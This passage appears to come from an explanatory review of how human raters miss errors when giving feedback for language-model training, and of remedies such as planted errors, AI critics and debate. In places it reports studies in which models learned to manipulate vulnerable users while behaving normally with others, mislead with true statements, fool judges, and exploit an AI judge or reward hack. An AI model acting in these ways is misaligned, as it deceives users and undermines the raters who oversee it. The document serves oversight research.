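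*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned manipulative tactics to win approval. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved normally with everyone else, which would make the manipulation hard to find by checking a random sample of conversations.

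*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off after RLHF. More than 80 percent of the trained model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, but in a marketplace test the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead. Carroll, who worked on both the simulated-user study and the critique of Wen's experiment, agrees with Chandna and colleagues that optimizing for user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. They question how much of it comes from standard training on paid raters' feedback.

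## Can the rating task be changed so that raters notice more?

Training can penalize an error only if it shows up in the feedback, so one remedy is to help raters notice more errors. Developers can do this in several ways without asking an AI to judge the answers. Most of the changes researchers have tested help a little, but they take time or money, and few studies count the false alarms that come with the extra detections.

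### Warnings

A warning is easy to add, but it might only make raters more likely to object. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, an experiment with 419 people in the United States.

In one study, GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: one true, one with subtle fabrications and one with glaring fabrications. For example, one true answer gave a colour as white, the subtle version as pale violet and the glaring version as neon green. Each participant rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 to 5. For half of the participants, every answer carried the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

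If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a detection, people without the warning caught 25.3 percent of the subtle errors and 48.4 percent of the glaring ones. With the warning, they caught 31.8 and 57.4 percent. The average rating of true answers barely changed (3.98 without the warning and 4.00 with it), so the warning seems to have made people slightly better at telling errors from true answers, rather than just more suspicious of everything. But even with a warning on every answer and errors in two thirds of the answers, people still missed about two thirds of the subtle errors.

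Participants could also click "like" or "dislike". The warning made them dislike more of the faulty answers, but it didn't make them like fewer. Overall, participants liked 52 percent of the answers with subtle errors. A developer who trains on likes would therefore gain little from the warning. Nahar and colleagues chose not to ask whether participants knew the right answers, because the question would have made both groups more careful, so the experiment can't show whether the warning helped people use knowledge they already had.

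Raters who see the same line on hundreds of answers may also stop noticing it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a hint that alertness fades quickly. They had 36 programmers use an AI coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code had a silent defect, which passed the study's automatic checks, and in two others it had a defect that failed them. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These subgroups are small, though, and overall the participants who had already seen a failure in that round did no better than those who hadn't.

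### One claim at a time

A rater comparing two explanations of the seasons can miss the false claim that Christmas in Sydney falls in the middle of winter, because the explanation around it is right. Listing that claim separately and asking whether it is true makes the rater judge it directly. Checking every statement against a source would also catch errors that the rater doesn't suspect or couldn't recognize.

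Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested an interface in which GPT-4 splits each answer into single claims but doesn't judge them. The interface lists the claims next to the full text and draws links between similar claims in the two answers. In an online experiment, 160 people each compared ten pairs of answers, five with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Accuracy rose from 61.6 to 66.3 percent with the new interface, and each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, when the researchers left out ratings from people who were completely certain.

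"Accuracy" here means agreement with the existing HH-RLHF labels, so a participant could be marked wrong for catching an error that the original rater missed. The result shows that splitting helps people agree with earlier raters about which answer is more helpful, but it provides little evidence about embedded errors.

The interface might even hide such errors, because it uses a lighter gray for claims that seem less relevant to the question. A remark about Christmas in Sydney isn't central to why the Earth has seasons, so the interface could fade that remark, which is the only false claim in the answer.

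Checking each claim against a source would take much longer than 18 seconds. At one minute per search, the sixteen searches in the earlier example would take 16 minutes. Developers could limit the checking to a sample of answers, or to subjects where errors do the most harm. Just asking people to explain what is wrong is less thorough than going through every claim. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that the human-written explanations in an existing dataset often left out errors, which experts then had to add.

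### Marking errors before giving a score

If raters highlight errors before they give a score, they can report an error in an answer they still prefer, which a preference label doesn't allow. The reward model also learns which sentence to penalize.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried this with a small model that answered questions from reference passages. Workers highlighted text that was irrelevant or repetitive and text that was false or unsupported by the passages, and they noted missing information. A separate reward model learned each type of fault, and the reward models for the first two types scored the answer piece by piece. The model trained this way made fewer factual errors than one trained on ordinary preferences. Evaluators preferred its answers 30.5 percent of the time and the other model's 24.5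 percent, and rated the rest as ties.

Workers spent about six minutes per question on either kind of feedback. In that time they highlighted errors in one answer or made six comparisons among four answers, so a developer gets different amounts of data for the same money. The same group of workers gave the feedback and evaluated the trained models, so if they tended to overlook certain errors, they would have done so both times.

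In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) measured how much people miss when they highlight errors in machine translations. They asked translators and bilingual speakers to mark the errors in German translations and then score each one from 0 to 100. In some translations, the researchers had replaced part of the text with random words. People highlighted this nonsense only 56 percent of the time, but they scored the damaged version below the original 86 percent of the time. Some raters evidently lowered their score without marking the error, so it is worth collecting an overall score as well as highlights. A group of specialists, who also had to classify each error, marked the nonsense 76 percent of the time, but they took 49 seconds per passage instead of 34 and were paid twice as much per hour.

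Reading the text a second time helps more. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators review error marks, some of them their own. When the translators reviewed their own marks, they deleted only about a tenth and added 30 percent more for Chinese-English translations and 41 percent more for English-German. They had the same text and the same knowledge both times, so they could probably have recognized most of the added errors the first time. This is some of the best evidence that skilled raters overlook errors they are able to see. Separate groups of raters also agreed more after the second pass, which suggests that many of the additions were real errors.

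One drawback is that the text must be read a second time. Another is that people may trust marks that are already there. When Riley and colleagues inserted false marks on correct text, the translators left 13 percent of those marks unchanged in one language pair and 25 percent in the other. A few translators accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79 percent.

Highlighting also produces doubtful marks. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 human annotations and judged 45.3 percent of them correct. Some of the others may have marked a real problem but put it in the wrong category. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same summaries, and their marks overlapped by only 0.11 to 0.20 on the stricter measure, where 1 is a perfect match. One person's highlights are therefore a poor guide to all the errors in a text.

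### Planting known errors

None of these changes tells a company how many errors its raters still miss. To find out, it can plant errors of its own. Suppose a rater's batch contains 20 planted errors and the rater catches 12. The rater also reports 9 real errors, which somebody else confirms. The detection rate for planted errors is 12/20, or 60 percent. If the rate is the same for real errors, the batch contained about

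9/0.60 = 15

real errors, and the rater missed 6 of them.

The estimate is rough with so few planted errors. A rater who catches 12 of 20 could plausibly have a long-run detection rate from 36 to 81 percent, which would put the number of real errors between 11 and 25. Planting more errors narrows this range.

A larger problem is the assumption that planted and natural errors are equally hard to see. If a rater finds 9 natural errors but catches only 30 percent of them, the batch contained 30 and the rater missed 21. People who plant errors tend to choose facts they know and changes they can easily verify, whereas a model's own mistakes may concern obscure facts and fit smoothly into the text. Training may also have removed the natural errors that raters notice most easily. Planted errors can also differ widely in difficulty. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 28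 of 71 silent defects overall, but the rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. A company that planted only the easiest defects would badly overestimate how many errors its raters catch.

Reusing mistakes that models have made should reduce the mismatch, but only partly, because the company can reuse only mistakes that somebody has found. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends test items that look like ordinary ones and have very certain answers. In its experiments, such items revealed more about raters' behavior than the usual attention checks, which tell raters which option to pick.

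A rater who fails such a test isn't necessarily careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models raters as either giving an item their full attention or choosing at random. Someone who reads the whole answer and still misses the mistake about Sydney fits neither description. A company that used this model to set pay could penalize raters who made an honest effort.

Planted errors can also keep raters alert by making errors more common, as in the laboratory. This takes a lot of extra reading. If 10 of 100 answers contain an error, a company has to add 80 faulty answers to make half the batch faulty. On the original 100 answers, the rater in the earlier calculation would then catch about 8 of the 10 errors instead of 2, but would also object to about 21 sound answers instead of 1. That could be worthwhile if a second person checks the objections before they become labels.

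Epping and colleagues, whose field experiment with blood cells found the same trade-off, advise companies to keep two sets of known items. The set for measuring raters should contain errors as often as real work does, while the set for giving them feedback can contain them more often. Feedback may also help in other ways. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects participants caught rose from 28 to 51 percent. But every participant saw the results, so practice could explain the improvement.

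### Asking how sure raters are

A company could ask raters how sure they are, which takes only seconds, and send the doubtful cases to someone else, but confidence was a weak signal of missed errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' laboratory experiment. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks (79 percent) where they had missed a silent defect. Their average confidence on those tasks was only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than on tasks where they had caught one.

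Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the code worked better. Their average answer was 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. Comparing a rater's answer with their own usual answers was more informative than comparing different people's answers, since some people give higher ratings than others. However, participants answered after finishing the task, so finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough.

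Doubt can also be useful when a company combines several people's judgments. In Epping and colleagues' field experiment, some participants gave the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. When cancerous cells were rare in the feedback, labels based on nine yes-or-no answers missed 28 percent of them. Averaging nine probabilities worked better, and after the researchers used images with known answers to correct for people's tendency to give too low a probability, the averages missed about 9 percent and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the healthy cells.

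Nobody seems to have tried this correction on embedded errors in text. It works only if people feel some doubt about the faulty items, and many who miss a false detail feel very little. It might still catch some of the errors in *Is That Clear?*, where people often suspected something was wrong but approved the paragraph anyway.

### Matching raters to the subject and language

In the laboratory, experts catch more errors in their own field, and Dissanayake and colleagues similarly found that more skilled programmers caught more silent defects. Beginners caught 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The exact percentages mean little, because participants rated their own skill and only six were beginners and seven were advanced.

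Companies already match raters to tasks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks. They could search the web but not use language models.

The close agreement between raters doesn't show that the matching worked, because agreement was practically the same on general questions, which had no such entry requirements, as on science and code. Wang and colleagues also collected three to five ratings for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed widely. If four raters miss an error and slightly prefer the faulty answer, while a fifth notices it and strongly prefers the other one, this procedure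 discards the fifth rating. Companies that hire experts for what they notice should review a lone dissenting rating before discarding it.

The case for using native speakers is even weaker. People may miss more errors in a foreign language, but the laboratory evidence is limited. Wang and colleagues required raters to be fluent but did not compare native speakers with other fluent raters.

### Leaving the checkable parts to programs

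A program that runs code or compares a number with a known answer tests every output in the same way, whether or not anything looks wrong, so it avoids knowledge neglect and the effects of rarity and fatigue. Developers already use such checks for whole tasks in mathematics and programming, but they could also use them for parts of an answer. For a programming question, tests could check whether the code works, and raters could judge only whether the explanation is clear and correct.

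However, the tests have to cover what matters. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment all passed the automatic checks, and participants missed most of these defects even though the instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality. Raters may feel reassured by a passing test about things it didn't check. Training can make this worse. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, the resulting programs fooled human judges more often. Good tests also take skill to write, and people can overlook a missing test just as they overlook a faulty line.

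Facts in ordinary prose are harder to check automatically, because the program has to find a suitable source and determine whether it supports the claim. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave AI annotators a fact-checking tool. On long factual answers, the AI annotators with this tool agreed with the known correct labels more often than human annotators did. But a language model still has to interpret the source, and it can make mistakes.

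## Do AI critics and debate solve the problem or move it?

A language model can also help raters by pointing out what may be wrong with an answer, while leaving the judgment to them. A rater who overlooks the mistake about Sydney knows the relevant fact but has no reason to stop at that sentence. An AI critic could point out that Sydney is in the southern hemisphere, so Christmas falls in summer there. The rater then has one claim to check instead of eight. They still have to recall the relevant fact, but the criticism makes that easier.

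AI critics are based on the idea that raters can check a flaw someone else points out more easily than they can find it themselves. This is most plausible for errors that raters know enough to correct. If a rater doesn't know the relevant fact, a false critique can look as good as a true one unless it includes evidence the rater can check.

### OpenAI's early critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticize summaries of stories and articles. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. A typical critique was that a summary described a medieval kingdom but didn't mention that it was in a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. They also found 50 percent more of the flaws that other people had planted in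 misleading summaries. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model's critiques.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, although those summaries were harder to fault. But the measurements suggested that a model could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw. Similarly, human raters who vaguely doubt a paragraph but can't identify the error rarely object.

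Two years later, another OpenAI team trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The team needed programs with known bugs, so it paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to confirm that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't enforce this rule strictly. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the team used these ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

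To compare CriticGPT with people, the team asked contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data to review the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

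McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the reviewers missed bugs, in order of importance. The reviewers made fewer comments than the models, some of them lacked specific knowledge (for instance, of a particular Python library), and some bugs were very hard to spot. Haste is an unlikely explanation, since most of the programs were short. Knowledge neglect could explain some of the misses, but nobody tested whether the reviewers could have recognized the bugs they overlooked.

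CriticGPT also found problems in real training data. The team ran it on many answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

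These percentages may not be comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT criticized. If it criticized a quarter of all answers, 24 percent of those would be 6 percent of the total, and CriticGPT would have saved reading time without finding more errors. A persuasive critique may also have led contractors to mark down some answers that were fine.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

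A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. CriticGPT's critiques contained far more imaginary bugs and petty complaints than human critiques did. Contractors who edited its critiques covered many more of the serious problems than contractors working alone, and about as many as CriticGPT alone. The edited critiques contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those from contractors working alone.

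An invented example shows how much depends on the person's editing. Suppose a critic performs like Ben in the earlier example, and 50 of 1,000 answers contain an error. The critic would flag 40 of the faulty answers and 228 of the 950 sound ones.

| Who decides | Errors caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, without a critic | 30 | 95 |
| A rater who accepts every flag | 40 | 228 |
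| A rater who accepts 90% of correct flags and 50% of wrong ones | 36 | 114 |
| A rater who accepts 90% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones | 36 | 23 |

A rater who is good at checking flags catches more errors than Ana and raises fewer false alarms. A rater who accepts half of the wrong flags also catches more errors than Ana, but raises more false alarms.

The table leaves out the 10 faulty answers that the critic didn't flag. Ana would catch 6 of them if she kept reading as carefully as before and the critic's misses were independent of hers. She would catch none if she read only the flagged passages, or if the critic missed only errors that she misses too.

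A critic could therefore just move the problem. The rater now has to judge a fluent critique, may stop looking for errors it doesn't mention, and gets no help with those that both the critic and the answering model miss. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the risk that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

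### Debate

A persuasive critique is hard to judge, so debate adds an opponent. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. If one debater makes a false claim, the other gains by exposing it. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

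Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges began with almost no idea which of two answers was right, and after a debate they chose correctly 84 percent of the time. In the comparison sessions, known as "consultancy", a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges there were right 74 percent of the time, and advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled them in 40 percent of cases.

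Debate didn't remove the problem of inattention. In 38 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, they had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. There were only about 25 such debates, but they show that people can overlook an error even after someone has pointed it out. In 46 percent, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. (A debate could have both faults.)

Debate was no better than a single adviser when GPT-4 did the arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with similar stories in which more capable debaters did better. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with one AI adviser and 88 percent after a debate between two AIs.

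Khan and colleagues also selected the most persuasive of several arguments to show to AI judges. More persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate when there were two debaters, but less accurate when there was a single adviser. This is a good reason to prefer debate to a lone critic if training will make models more persuasive. But the result depended on verified quotations. Without them, Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story and the judge could not tell.

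These judges missed errors mainly because they lacked the text, whereas a rater reading about Christmas in Sydney usually has the facts they need. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate experiments often use judges who lack the decisive evidence, and that an earlier study of mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains from debate over a single adviser.

Two newer experiments used claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who held mainstream scientific views, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 percent after a debate, but fell from 63.4 to 55.9 percent after they heard only one side from a single adviser.

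*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, which recruited 507 people and used arguments from Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate but didn't improve with a single adviser. The gain looks large partly because the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, too few for the nine-point gap in their final accuracy to be statistically significant.

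| Experiment | Without help | After a single adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, GPT-4 (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Stories, GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream views (2025) | 63–64% | 55.9% | 71.1% |
| Science and technology, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | 51.3% (adviser group), 41.3% (debate group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

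The comparison with a single adviser probably flatters debate, because a real critic isn't under orders to be wrong half of the time.

Judges' confidence was a useful signal in debates. When judges were at least 75 percent confident in an answer, they were right 94 percent of the time in Khan and colleagues' experiment and 74 percent of the time in Carro and colleagues'. Developers could send the less confident answers to other judges. Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models is riskier. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a change that was not statistically significant. AI judges can also accept a false statement about which answer they chose.

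### Evidence without a verdict

The closest test of AI help in finding embedded errors comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online whether each of 1,918 sentences from real Gemini answers was accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The fact-checker alone was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters and 80.6 percent for the majority vote of several raters.

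Human raters did better than the AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Their majority vote was right on 71.3 percent of these, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. Jain and colleagues got 89.3 percent of all sentences right by using the human votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest.

They then tested which parts of the fact-checker's output helped raters with the difficult sentences. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 84 to 86 percent of the time when the verdict was correct, up from 71.3 percent without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than without help, even though they had been warned that the AI could be mistaken. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

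Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence, without the fact-checker's verdict, worked better. When the verdict was correct, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When it was wrong, they did no worse than without help, at 64.0 percent compared with 61.5. After the researchers collected more votes from raters who saw the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3 percent. A one-round debate display, with one argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate", neither helped nor hurt, possibly because raters ignored it.

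A quotation gives a rater something to compare with the sentence, but the rater still has to make the comparison. Seeing the fact beside a single sentence while judging it may help more than studying the fact beforehand, which hardly reduced the Moses illusion. However, Jain and colleagues had already picked out the sentence, so their raters didn't have to find the error in a whole answer.

The benefit also disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later round, unassisted raters were right 82.7 percent of the time, up from 75.1, and showing raters the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. A company that tests an AI assistant on new raters could therefore misjudge its effect on experienced ones.

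### Do people keep looking for other errors?

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that over-reliance can be hard to see in overall accuracy. Their 416 raters did tasks that included checking facts, spotting deception and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Without help, the majority answer of three raters was right 62.5 percent of the time. Accuracy was 61.7 percent when raters saw up to three possible answers, each with a short argument, and 64.5 percent when a model split the task into parts and filled in the answers where its confidence was fairly high.

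These averages hide a large drop in accuracy on questions that the model got wrong, where raters were most needed. On those questions, accuracy fell from 36.7 percent without help to 20.6 percent with the list of answers. For the model that supplied the subtasks, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. Raters did better with help when the model was right, which kept the overall result nearly level.

The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups could explain part of the drop. The raters also saw answers rather than critiques. But they can't simply have followed the model's ranking, because Shi and colleagues hid it and shuffled the list. When the model's top answer was wrong but the list included a correct one, raters who picked from the list chose the correct answer only 11 percent of the time in a test of deception and 16 percent in a test about values.

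The CriticGPT experiment is weaker evidence that people stop looking for errors. Contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments but added their own less often. They could have been relying on the critic to find the bugs, or there could have been few bugs left to find. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant two errors in an answer, have a critic flag one, and count how often raters find the other. None of these studies did this. Flagging one error might even draw attention away from the other, as typos did in Hsu and Kaiser's experiments with Moses-type questions.

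Raters could also record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this because other research has found that it reduces over-reliance on AI. It would keep a record of the errors raters noticed on their own, but they would have to read the whole answer first, which is some of the work a critic is supposed to save them.

### Shared blind spots

If a model wrote the sentence about Sydney because it had learned the seasons incorrectly, a critic built from the same model would probably accept it. Saunders and colleagues trained each model jointly to write and criticize summaries, so that the critic would have the writer's knowledge of any mistakes. For the same reason, the critic is unlikely to recognize a mistake that comes from something the writer never learned.

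Using a critic from another company may help less than hoped. Shi and colleagues compared the errors of Claude Sonnet, Gemini and groups of people on the same questions. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. On 12.7 percent of all questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the people would have been right 78.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone. But nobody has that knowledge, and the automatic methods Shi and colleagues tried were on average slightly worse than using the better of the two.

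Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, found a similar pattern in software. They collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months. They gave AI coding agents the code from before the fixes, and the best agent found only 20.8 percent of the bugs. A panel of AI judges judged about 85 percent of the agents' reports to be real bugs, and a researcher who checked a sample by hand mostly agreed with the panel.

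The agents tended to find different kinds of bugs than the maintainers fixed. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19 percent of the agents' reports and 10 percent of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle some kinds of input made up 8 percent of the reports and 18 percent of the fixes. An AI critic is therefore a useful addition to human reviewers, but all ten models reported a similar mix, so a second AI critic may mostly repeat the first one's findings. Maintainers choose which bugs to fix and may learn about many from users, so the comparison doesn't measure ability alone. It also doesn't test how well a model reviews its own code.

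A critic's value also depends on the task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. With so few pairs, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

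People were sometimes good critics of each other's ratings on this task. Baig and colleagues had pairs of researchers discuss their ratings and then revise them. Agreement with researchers from a different discussion rose from 53 to 68 percent, although the higher figure includes only ratings that people felt strongly about. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and a colleague who has read the same text can correct that without special expertise.

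### What happens when a model trains against the critic?

A critic can reduce the total number of errors and still leave the remaining ones harder to find. In the earlier selection example, 15 percent of a policy's answers contained a subtle error that only a tenth of raters noticed. Training at λ = 0.5 raised that share to 23.5 percent. Suppose a critic can flag half these errors, and half the raters then notice the flagged ones. The flagged errors now score -0.73 instead of +0.18, while the unflagged errors still score +0.18.

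| Share of answers | Before training | After training without a critic | After training with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle errors the critic can flag | 7.5% | 11.7% | 2.1% |
| Subtle errors the critic misses | 7.5% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| All errors, including obvious ones | 30% | 23.5% | 15.2% |

The critic removes more than a third of the errors that would otherwise remain after training. But the errors it misses become slightly more common than without it, and they make up most of the errors that remain. A developer who tested the trained model with the same critic would find few errors. This result depends on the critic consistently missing the same kinds of error. If it flagged a random half of the errors each time, every kind would be penalized some of the time.

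McAleese and colleagues warned that critics might introduce consistent biases into the labels, and they didn't test whether labels made with CriticGPT's help led to a better model. Carro and colleagues describe two recent experiments that trained models with debate. In one, debate led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than standard AI feedback did. In the other, the AI judge became more accurate on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit its weaknesses.
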